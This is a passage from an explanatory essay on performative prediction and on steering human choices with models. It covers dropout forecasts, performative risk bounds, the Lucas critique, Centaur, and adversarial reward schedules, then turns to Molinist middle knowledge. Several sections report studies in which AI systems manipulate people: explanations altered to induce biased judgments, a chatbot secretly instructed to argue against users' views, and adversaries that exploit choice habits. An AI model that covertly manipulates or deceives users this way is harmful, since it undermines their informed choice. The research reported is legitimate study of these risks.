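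The estimate also combines all of the label's effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. If the true effect is near zero, schools may have given no extra help or help that didn't work, or the label may have done harm that canceled out the benefit of the help. Kennise Perry, a former student, told The Markup for *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that by listing children as high-risk, "you're already labeling them".

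Students at every score level graduated more often than the system predicted. A successful self-defeating forecast would produce that pattern, but so would a badly fitted model. Some gaps were very large. For example, White students with a graduation rate of 80% typically had scores around 0.35. The cutoff estimates can't rule out a large effect on students with such low scores, but they give little reason to think that extra help explains a 45-point gap.

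The researchers also tried the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. They trained one model to predict graduation from facts about the students, and another from the same facts plus the system's scores and labels. The two models were equally accurate, with a squared loss of 0.052, so this test showed no sign that the forecasts had influenced anyone. This is weak evidence because the method only works if similar students receive somewhat different forecasts. Those differences came only from the system's yearly retraining, which may have changed the forecasts too little.

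Even a very accurate dropout forecast doesn't estimate how students will respond to help. Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only school and district data, such as average test scores and local income. The 11% of students it ranked as most at risk had a graduation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for those chosen by a model that also used individual records, so the individual model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises every student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, both lists lead to the same number of extra graduates. The students on the school-based list also had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers think they might respond better to help. A school would need to know whether they do to choose between the lists.

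### Trying out models

A forecaster who can't learn enough from old records can deploy new models and see how people respond. The simplest approach is to try many models and keep the one with the lowest loss. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows how to do this with fewer trials by making better use of the data from each one.

After deploying a model θ, the forecaster can calculate the loss that any other model φ would have had on the same people. The unknown part is the steering term, since nobody has responded to φ yet. If the sensitivity of the data is at most ε, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change, then

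|PR(φ) − Risk(φ, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖φ − θ‖.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call the resulting limits on PR(φ) performative confidence bounds. If the lower bound for φ is above the upper bound for another model, φ has the higher risk, and the forecaster can discard it without deploying it.

For the coin that follows its forecast, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, L is 1 if θ ranges from 0 to 0.5. The forecaster deploys the ordinary model, θ = 0.2, and finds a performative risk of 0.202. On the same tosses, the model with θ = 0.5, which is certain of heads when X = 1, would have had a loss of 0.28. Deploying that model could reduce its loss by at most 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, to 0.25, which is still above 0.202, so the forecaster can rule it out. The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.14 or above 0.34. One deployment therefore eliminates 60% of the range, and the optimal model, θ = 0.25, is still a candidate.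 The forecaster could not have ruled out any model from the score of 0.202 alone, without the record of the tosses.

However, the forecaster must already have an upper limit on how strongly people respond. Suppose the coin is fair apart from the forecast's influence but follows it closely, with ε = 0.75, and the forecaster wrongly assumes that ε is at most 0.1. If it deploys the stable model, θ = 0, the assumed limit rules out every model above 0.1, including the optimal model, θ = 0.5, which has half the risk of the model in use. With the correct limit, this deployment would rule out no models. The forecaster would discover its mistake if it then tried θ = 0.1, because heads would come up 57.5% of the time when X = 1, and under its assumption they should come up at most 51% of the time.

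The full method works in phases. In each one, the forecaster spreads trial models across the remaining range, collects enough data on each to estimate losses to within a set tolerance, and discards the models that can be ruled out. The next phase repeats this with half the tolerance. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure performance by regret, which adds up how much worse each deployed model was than the optimal one. They prove that the average regret per deployment shrinks toward zero, but the decline can be very slow. Its speed depends on a number d, which is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. Halving the part of their bound that comes from people's responses takes about eight times as many deployments if d is 1 and about 4,000 times as many if d is 10, which is impractical for a company that updates its model weekly.

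Bad models also harm the people the forecaster tries them on. A borrower who defaults because a trial model set the interest rate too high doesn't recover when the bank drops the model. Using the confidence bounds avoids some of these trials, but the method may still deploy a model already known to be poor if doing so would provide information about better models nearby.

Regret counts only the forecaster's loss, so it doesn't measure this harm. In Perdomo's dropout example, the forecast that drives nearly every student out of school would add no more regret than the one that keeps nearly every student in. The forecaster could add the harm to its loss function, and the same kind of bound would still apply, but people would still be subject to the early trials.

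### Changing people and learning about them

Trials can also make the data less useful for other purposes. Suppose a job center in Bavaria predicts who will stay unemployed, sends those people to training, and wants to know whether its model would work in the rest of Germany. The people in its records are no longer a normal sample of job seekers, because some have had training. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how wrong a model trained on such data can be, but these become weaker as the model changes more people. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

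The researchers illustrated the trade-off with German employment records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012. After 14 days, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of them, or about 3%. For a model retrained on the changed records, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that its average loss on the original population would be at most 0.3 higher than its loss on those records. That is a wide margin, because under the logarithmic loss they used, a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The 3% who changed accounted for 0.29 of the margin, and the limited size of the sample accounted for the other 0.01.

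However, the 3% doesn't measure the effect of forecasts, because the records contained no predictions and people's circumstances change for many reasons in two weeks after losing a job. For that reason, Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of their formulas. In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, they simulated sending between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that everyone who went found a job. The guarantee became weaker as they sent more people.

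These guarantees cover even a strange worst case, in which the people in the sample do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, as if drivers in San Francisco trusted a navigation app and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area defied it. Actual errors could be much smaller than the bounds.

Sending people to training makes it harder to find out how job seekers fare without it, but it can also provide evidence of what training does, as long as the job center records whom it sent and has similar people to compare them with. The trade-off is therefore compatible with the lender's coin tosses, which changed people's forecasts in order to learn from the changes. Rodemann and colleagues use both kinds of evidence. Their guarantees are tightest for the first model, which the job center trained before anyone had responded, and they use the later data to estimate what share of people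 will respond when that model goes nationwide.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's behavior depends on the policy they expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique. He applied it to the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. Some economists had concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on people not expecting the inflation. If a government raised inflation on purpose and kept it high, workers and businesses would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would disappear.

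The lender's records pose a similar problem, because the pattern "borrowers miss 3x payments" held while the lender predicted 2x and may fail when the lender changes its forecasts. Lucas's remedy was to estimate things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences, and use them to work out how people would behave under each policy. M plays a similar role for Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, since under their assumptions it stays the same whichever model the lender deploys.

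But M can change too. The lender might learn from its coin tosses exactly how a higher forecast affects a borrower, and then adopt a new rule based on the results. Once borrowers work out the rule, they may pay off certain debts just before applying. The experiment could not have revealed this, because paying off debts could not change the result of a coin toss.

A small experiment can also mislead a forecaster when people affect one another. A navigation service could send a random 1% of drivers down a side road and find that they save ten minutes. If it then sends everyone that way, the side road jams. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that in such cases, changing one person's forecast has a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone, even if that person receives the same forecast either way.

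Lucas's argument is consistent with some patterns surviving a policy change. Wisconsin's scores kept ranking students reasonably well for years while schools were using them. That may be because the labels made so little difference. If so, we can't use this record to predict what would happen if schools began to act forcefully on the labels.

### Models of human choice

A forecaster might avoid trials by starting with a general model of how people choose. If the model captured something that stays the same across situations, as Lucas hoped preferences would, it could predict responses to circumstances that nobody has tried yet. The most ambitious attempt described here is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

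Psychology experiments provide better evidence than a bank's records of how circumstances affect choices, at least for the kinds of choices people make in a laboratory. In an experiment, the researcher usually decides which options and rewards people face, whereas a bank sets each borrower's rate according to how risky the borrower already looks.

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose choices they had left out of the training. Its average logarithmic loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared.

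For a forecaster who plans to change people's circumstances, predicting new people in familiar experiments is the easy case, so Binz and colleagues also tested predictions on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the typical probability assigned to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the paper's reported losses.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
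| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Structure: three options to learn about instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Subject: logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur did better in every comparison, but some of the new experiments were closer to its training data than others. The magic carpet task had the same structure as a task in the training data, with a different story. The training data had no task with exactly three options to learn about, but it had some with more. Logical reasoning was the least familiar subject, and Centaur's predictions there were much less certain and only slightly better than Llama's. Centaur also did better than Llama and smaller models across six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

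The researchers then let Centaur play some of the experiments by itself, responding to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. This is closer to what a planner needs, because a planner has no record of people's earlier choices in a new situation. In a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, Centaur scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. In another task, its simulated players used the same range of strategies as the human players. Centaur had trained on these kinds of tasks, so the results don't establish that it can simulate people in unfamiliar situations.

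The team that built Centaur ran all the tests, which were of private prediction. The participants had made their choices before Centaur existed, so they could not react to its forecasts or learn that someone was using a model of them. Nobody had used the model to choose their circumstances, either. A planner might search thousands of possible situations for one in which Centaur predicts the choice the planner wants. That search would be more likely than these tests to turn up Centaur's mistakes, because it favors situations where Centaur overestimates the chance of that choice.

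## Experiments that steer people with models of their choices

The tests of Centaur measured how well it predicted people's choices. A few other experiments have used a model of people's choices to decide what new participants would face, then checked whether those participants did what the researchers intended. The models were much smaller than Centaur, and most of the choices were very simple.

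In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions to train a small neural network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to control the learner model by choosing the stimuli or rewards it received. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than volunteers could have supplied. Finally, they ran the adversary on new people.

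In one task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It was meant to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't succeed just by paying more for the target. Anyone who picked the same square every time would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was.

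In another task, people had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 signals. The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' earnings.

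| Task | People in the training data | New people | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time | 50%, if people had no preference |
| Key press | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 errors with signals in random order |
| Investment, selfish partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more | Partner that repaid at random |
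| Investment, fair partner | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Partner that repaid at random |

All four differences were statistically significant, but some comparisons were easier tests than others. The selfish partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Many people could have thought of that strategy without a neural network, and a partner that repays at random is easy to beat. The effect in the key-press task was small, about two extra errors in 350 signals.

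The two-square result is more impressive because the payment rule forced the adversary to use people's habits. The adversary typically began with a run of payments on the target. Once a person was mostly choosing the target, it used up the other square's 25 payments on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary made the other square pay on the next turn.

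An adversary trained this way, or a planner who searched through Centaur's predictions, might learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of people's habits. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. Their adversary got the learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time and people to choose it 70% of the time, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over to people. The researchers suggest that some of the loss may have come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people they tested.

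### How much the model contributes

We can't tell from the 70% figure how much the adversary's model of people helped, because a schedule designed without one might also have beaten 50%. Dezfouli and colleagues provide some evidence. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, the standard learning method that Krueger and colleagues also tested. This adversary got the target chosen 73.4% of the time against Q-learning, but only 58.1% of the time against the learner model trained on people. Against that learner model, the adversary with the wrong model had less than a third of the effect of the one with the right model. Both of these results come from simulations, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

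A competition tested the same question on human participants. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced it in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, and Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed their two-square task from it. Academic teams designed reward schedules to push people toward one option, some using quantitative models of choice and others using qualitative principles from psychology. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that the model-based approach was the most successful. This is better evidence for the value of a model than a comparison with 50%, because the rival schedules were also designed to steer people. But the result covers only one task, and it shows more about the best entries than about what a typical team could do with a model.

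Dan and colleagues also propose using such contests to compare theories of choice. If two models fit old records about equally well, researchers can design a schedule from each and see which moves people more. This is a harder test than low error after deployment, which a forecaster can sometimes achieve just because people do what it predicts. But a model could still do well if it captured one exploitable habit and got the rest of human choice wrong.

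People also differ in how easily such schedules move them. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted very small networks to people's behavior in two-option and key-press tasks with adversarial rewards, and classified 36% of people as resistant. A person's pattern of choices before the manipulation predicted susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60, and the resistant people had started out nearly indifferent. George and colleagues want to use this to protect users, by fitting a model to each user's records and flagging unusual changes. A company could also use the same measurement to choose which people to steer.

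### Explanations altered to change decisions

Reward schedules steer people only through rewards, but in other settings a steerer can alter the reasons people see. Many systems that advise on decisions show scores for how much each fact counted for or against their recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether changing these scores could change people's decisions when the recommendations stayed the same.

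Li and Yin asked participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. They collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a model to predict a decision from the case, an advice system's recommendation and the scores given to explain it. The model's accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%. Li and Yin then adjusted the scores, starting from random values and without access to the advice system, until the model predicted the decision they wanted. The scores had to add up in favor of the recommendation, but they didn't have to match the system's actual reasons.

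In the harmful version, the researchers tried to make people treat groups unequally, for example by judging that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In each task, between 65 and 92 new people saw altered explanations, while comparison groups of 59 to 89 saw explanations from one of two standard methods, SHAP or LIME. Everyone judged 15 cases.

Li and Yin measured the gap between groups in false positives and in false negatives. The altered explanations significantly widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks, and the false-negative gap in the bias task. The other five comparisons showed no clear effect, though one for toxicity was marginal. In a helpful version, with targets chosen by a method that combines human and machine judgments, accuracy rose in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

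Participants mostly noticed nothing odd. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, although they trusted the harmful version less than LIME in the toxicity task. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. The altered explanations looked like reasons and people could inspect them, but this gave little protection because nobody could compare them with the system's real reasons.

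It is less clear that the model of human behavior was necessary, because the comparison groups saw standard explanations rather than ones slanted by hand. Li and Yin cite earlier work in which handmade changes, such as hiding sensitive facts, misled people about whether to trust a system. Their model described people in general and used no information about the person making the decision, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such information would help someone steer that person.

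### How far a platform can move people

A platform can also steer people by changing what it displays first. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change people's behavior this way. For each person u, let z(u) be the person's present behavior and z_f(u) the behavior that would follow if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new ranking model. The firm's performative power is

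P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different two behaviors are. Suppose three viewers watch 30, 60 and 90 minutes of political videos a week, and a new ranking would change this to 50, 60 and 80 minutes. The changes are 20, 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 10. If no other available ranking would produce a larger average change, the platform's performative power is 10 minutes. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel, so a firm can have a lot of power even if the total viewing time barely moves.

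Performative power, P, limits how much a firm can gain by steering people to make its predictions more accurate. Let L again be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. Deploying a model can change its loss by at most LP from its loss on present data. The model that fits present data best therefore has a performative risk at most 2LP above the optimal model's, because the bound applies to both models. If P is close to zero, the firm loses little by fitting the data it has.

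The definition is based on the firm's most effective action, which an outsider may not be able to identify. But measuring the effect of any action the firm could take gives a lower limit. Hardt and colleagues suggest using cases in which one item narrowly beats another to a better position on the page, much as the Wisconsin researchers compared students on either side of a cutoff. In search advertising, moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase.

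In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on online search without needing the search company's cooperation. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' search results in the background, imitating changes to the search algorithm. They used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how the arrangement affects what people choose. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* page, their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service.

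This experiment is closer to daily life than the two-square task, because people were looking for things they wanted. But the arrangements were random, so they didn't depend on a model of the person searching. A search company can redirect a lot of traffic knowing little more than that people tend to click near the top of the page. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, tailoring decisions to individuals increases a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes can have no power, because people would leave whichever one made demands on them.

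### Players who learn

Steering also becomes harder if people learn how the steerer behaves. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which a computer program plays a travel agent. In each of ten rounds, the agent has seven reviews of a hotel and sends the player one of them. The player sees the review's text but not its score, then decides whether to go to the hotel. The player earns a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one.

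The agents followed different strategies. A greedy agent always sent the best review. An honest one sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Another sent the best review if the player had accepted its previous offer, and an average one otherwise. In total, 245 people made about 87,000 decisions against 12 agents, or about 355 decisions per person. Each person faced six agents and had to reach a target score before moving to the next.

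Shapira and colleagues tried to predict how people would respond to agents that were missing from the training data. They added simulated players who became more likely to make the right decision as the game went on, whatever strategy the agent used. This improved accuracy by 7.1% in the hardest 15% of cases, and the assumption that players learn was important to the gain. Someone steering people with a fixed model of beginners would therefore make avoidable mistakes about experienced players.

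The game made learning unusually easy because players found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Someone who follows a search engine's top result rarely finds out what the tenth result would have offered. Participants in Li and Yin's experiment also saw no true explanations to learn from. People's ability to adapt limits steering, but they need feedback to adapt, and a steerer can sometimes withhold it.

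### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a much longer period. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built, starting four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the voters used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

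The researchers measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved it by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more precise scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When it did mention basic income, it used a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. After adjusting for users who never encountered the subject, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

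Some of the gap may come from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. In an earlier test on the same platform, conversations favorable to social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.22, still about six times the effect of the covert arguments.

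Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

This result is good evidence against simply adding a hidden instruction to a chatbot as a way to change opinions. It is much weaker evidence about steering with a model of each person. The chatbot chose which side to argue based on the user's existing opinion, and it could draw on personal details that users had provided. But nobody fitted a model of how each user responded to different arguments, and the instruction did not change over the weeks. Velez and colleagues mention research that finds similarly modest effects from tailoring political messages to their audience, so a better model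 of each user may not have helped much.

Open conversations don't reveal much about models of the person either, because a chatbot can persuade people by having a lot to say. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This result doesn't show how much the experts and the AI both gained by adapting to the listener, but it gives no sign that the AI won by understanding the listener better.

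Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the world outside them. Velez and colleagues' finding that openings are scarce helps explain why, since a chatbot can argue about basic income only in a suitable conversation. This scarcity doesn't limit every kind of steering, because a search engine has to choose what to put at the top of every results page.

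### From a hundred choices to a life

The adversary in the two-square task had advantages that nobody has when trying to steer a person's life. It controlled every payment, and people had only two options and no reason to care which one they chose. They couldn't ask a friend or look elsewhere for a better deal. The adversary was also trained on data from hundreds of people who had already done the same task. Someone deciding whether to change careers has many more options, and anyone trying to steer them would have few records of other people in the same position.

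A life also involves longer sequences of choices. If a plan needs ten choices to go a certain way, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. The adversary in the two-square task didn't need to get a whole sequence right, because the learner model followed each person's choices as they happened and the adversary could increase its payments when someone strayed from the target. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for steering people by frequent correction than for laying out their path in advance. The key-press adversary worked without watching the person, but it added only about two errors.

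Steering could work better over a longer period if small effects accumulated. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect was growing. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Both groups averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so heavier exposure might have a different effect. Dezfouli and colleagues measured choices only during the tasks, and a preference for one square may have ended when the payments did.

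A field experiment could separate the effect of a personal model from that of persuasion in general by giving two groups the same chatbot, with the same goal and equally frequent arguments. The chatbot would choose arguments for one group using a model fitted to each person's earlier responses, and give the other group the arguments that had worked best on average. The difference between the groups would be the effect of the personal model, and following both for months afterward would show whether it lasts.

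## Middle knowledge: knowing free responses before deciding

Someone who knew exactly how people would respond to every situation could make plans for them without experiments or later corrections. Molinists believe that God has this knowledge and used it in deciding what to create. Adams remarks in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* (1991) that anyone who knew how people would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

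Luis de Molina set out the doctrine of middle knowledge in his *Concordia* in 1588. He wanted to reconcile the belief that God plans the world's history in every detail with the belief that people have what philosophers now call libertarian freedom. A choice is free in this sense if the person could go either way given all the causes of the choice.

Molina's Dominican opponents, led by Domingo Báñez, believed that when God helps someone to do good, the help by its nature either guarantees the good act or is certain not to produce it. God could then know what people would do by knowing which kind of help he had decided to give. Molina objected that such help would leave people no real choice. He thought the same help could succeed or fail depending on whether the person consented. But then God could not foresee people's choices just by knowing his own plans, so Molina introduced middle knowledge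 to explain how God could foresee them. The dispute grew so heated that the Pope appointed a commission, which held 85 hearings and 47 debates. In 1607 Pope Paul V allowed both sides to defend their views but forbade either to call the other's views heretical.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Middle knowledge is named for its place between two kinds of knowledge that theologians already recognized. The table illustrates all three with the Gospel story of Peter, the disciple who denied knowing Jesus on the night of Jesus's arrest.

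| Kind of knowledge | Example | Could it have been false? | Does it depend on God's decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | Peter could deny Jesus or stay loyal | No | No |
| Middle | If people questioned Peter in the courtyard, he would freely deny Jesus | Yes | No |
| Free | Peter will deny Jesus | Yes | Yes |

Natural knowledge covers everything that could not have been otherwise, such as arithmetic and the full range of possibilities. Middle knowledge includes all the true counterfactuals of freedom, such as the one about Peter in the courtyard. Free knowledge covers what actually happens, which God knows because he knows what he has decided to create and how people would respond to it.

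The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* compares the order of God's natural, middle and free knowledge to the way knowing that one plus one equals two depends on understanding the numbers and symbols. Natural and middle knowledge are prevolitional, which means they come before God's decision about what to create, so he can use them in making it. Free knowledge is postvolitional, so it comes after the decision and can't inform it.

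The counterfactuals of freedom must be contingent, meaning they could have been false. As Adams explains, if it were a necessary truth that Peter would deny Jesus in the courtyard, then being there would make the denial unavoidable and Peter would not be free. The counterfactuals must also be outside God's control. If God made it true that Peter would deny Jesus there, God would be causing the denial to follow from the circumstances, and again Peter would not be free. Adams and other critics doubt there are any such truths about choices nobody ever makes, since nothing seems to exist that could make them true (the grounding objection).

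### Worlds that God cannot create

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could have gone. If Molinism is correct, God cannot create some possible worlds, because they contain free choices that people would not in fact make.

Corabi and Germino (2013), in *Prophecy, Foreknowledge, and Middle Knowledge*, explain this using terms from Thomas Flint, a leading modern Molinist. The true counterfactuals of freedom together form a "creaturely world-type", and all the possible worlds that share a world-type form a "galaxy". God can create only the worlds in the galaxy where the counterfactuals that are actually true hold, which Flint calls feasible worlds.

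Their example is a man named Curley, who may be offered a bribe of $5,000. Suppose God is deciding only whether someone offers Curley $5,000 or $20,000. Curley could accept or refuse either sum, so there are four possible worlds. If he would refuse the smaller bribe and accept the larger one, only two of the four are feasible. God cannot create the world in which Curley freely takes $5,000, or the one in which he freely turns down $20,000. If God forced Curley to choose differently, the choice would not be free.

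Molinists therefore distinguish two ways of bringing something about. God strongly actualizes the offer if he causes it directly. He weakly actualizes Curley's response by placing Curley in circumstances where Curley would freely give it.

How much this limits God depends on which counterfactuals are true. Adams notes that the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez thought God could obtain almost any free act he wanted by choosing the right circumstances, and found it "incredible" that God might lack this ability. The contemporary philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that the best patterns of free action may be unobtainable. For instance, if Curley would accept every bribe he could be offered, God could not create a world in which someone offers Curley a bribe and he freely refuses it. Plantinga uses this possibility to explain why a good God might create a world that contains evil. Reasoning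 alone can't establish whether Suárez was right, because the counterfactuals are contingent.

### Peter in the courtyard

In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him. Leaving this prophecy out for now makes it easier to follow how God would use middle knowledge.

God knows by natural knowledge that Peter could deny Jesus or admit to knowing him. Suppose he also knows by middle knowledge that Peter would deny Jesus if bystanders questioned him alone in the high priest's courtyard, but would admit to knowing him if another disciple stood beside him. God can bring about either response by choosing the circumstances. He might allow the denial because Peter's remorse would make him a humbler leader. He then creates a world in which Peter faces the bystanders alone, and Peter freely denies Jesus. God's free knowledge that Peter will deny Jesus follows from God's decision and his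 middle knowledge of what Peter would do alone.

This account explains how God could plan for free choices, but it doesn't explain how Peter can be free to stay loyal if God has always believed that he won't. If God cannot be mistaken, Peter denies Jesus in every possible world with the same past, including the same past beliefs of God. *More on Molinism* (Fischer, 2009) points out that Molinism assumes this problem has an answer but doesn't supply one. A Molinist could borrow an answer, for instance by arguing that God's past belief is not a fixed fact about the past because it is partly about what Peter does later.

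### Why the actual future comes too late

Some theologians think that God knows what people will freely do but not what they would have done in other circumstances. Philosophers call this simple foreknowledge. Several philosophers have argued that it would not help God plan at all.

*Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge* (Pruss, 2007) illustrates the difficulty using the example of someone deciding whether to take an aspirin for a headache. They need to know whether the headache would go away if they took the aspirin, and whether it would if they didn't. Knowing only that it will go away gives them no reason to take one. Knowing that it will go away because of the aspirin doesn't help either, because then they already know they will take it and seem to have nothing left to decide.

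Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, applies a similar argument to God. Suppose God foresees that King Saul will prove unfit to rule, and prepares for David to replace him by arranging David's victory over Goliath. If God knows the whole future, he already knows about the victory and his own part in it. Hasker argues as follows:

1. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the foreknowledge comes before the decision in the order of explanation.
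2. If God's foreknowledge includes the decision, the decision comes before the foreknowledge.
3. So God cannot base a decision on foreknowledge that already includes it.

In *Contra Hasker*, Hunt (2009) replies that this argument treats everything God foreknows as a single item. The same reasoning would prove that John cannot be both a father and a son, because fathers are born before their children and sons are born after their parents. John can be both, because his child and his parent are different people.

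Hunt's counterexample is a game of rock-paper-scissors between God and Satan. God silently chooses first, Satan then makes a free choice, and God reveals what he chose. If God foresees that Satan will choose scissors, he can choose rock and win. God chooses rock because he knows what Satan will choose, and that choice of rock in turn explains God's knowledge that he will choose it. Without foreknowledge God might lose, so foreknowledge is useful to him.

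The game refutes the claim that simple foreknowledge could never help, but it relies on God's choice being secret. If God announced rock, Satan could switch to paper, and there would be no choice of scissors for God to foresee. *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* (Hasker 2024) discusses the principle that a decision can't depend on a belief about a future event if that event depends on the decision. This principle separates the secret version of the game from the announced one. Dean Zimmerman, who accepts it, imagines God testing Adam and Eve at the same moment in distant parts of Eden. God could use foreknowledge of Adam's response to decide which fruit to offer Eve, or foreknowledge of Eve's response to decide something about Adam's test. He couldn't do both, because each response would then help to explain the other.

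Hasker doubts that real events are ever separate enough. In 1940, calm weather and fog helped Allied troops escape from Dunkirk after the Germans had surrounded them, and many people credited God. But if God arranged the weather because he foresaw the encirclement, the weather leading up to it would have affected the troop movements he foresaw. Hunt suggests that God could instead have spoiled the German air force's sausages. Hasker answers that even spoiling sausages give off heat and gas, whose effects might spread to the troops.

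That answer assumes that any difference in an event's causes, however small, makes it a different event. Without this assumption, a few stray molecules don't matter if the Germans would have surrounded the troops anyway. But then God would need to know what would have happened anyway, and simple foreknowledge doesn't include that. Hunt's game avoids the problem because a silent choice need not affect anything around Satan, but most ways of governing the world do affect people's surroundings.

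### A prophecy that changes the circumstances

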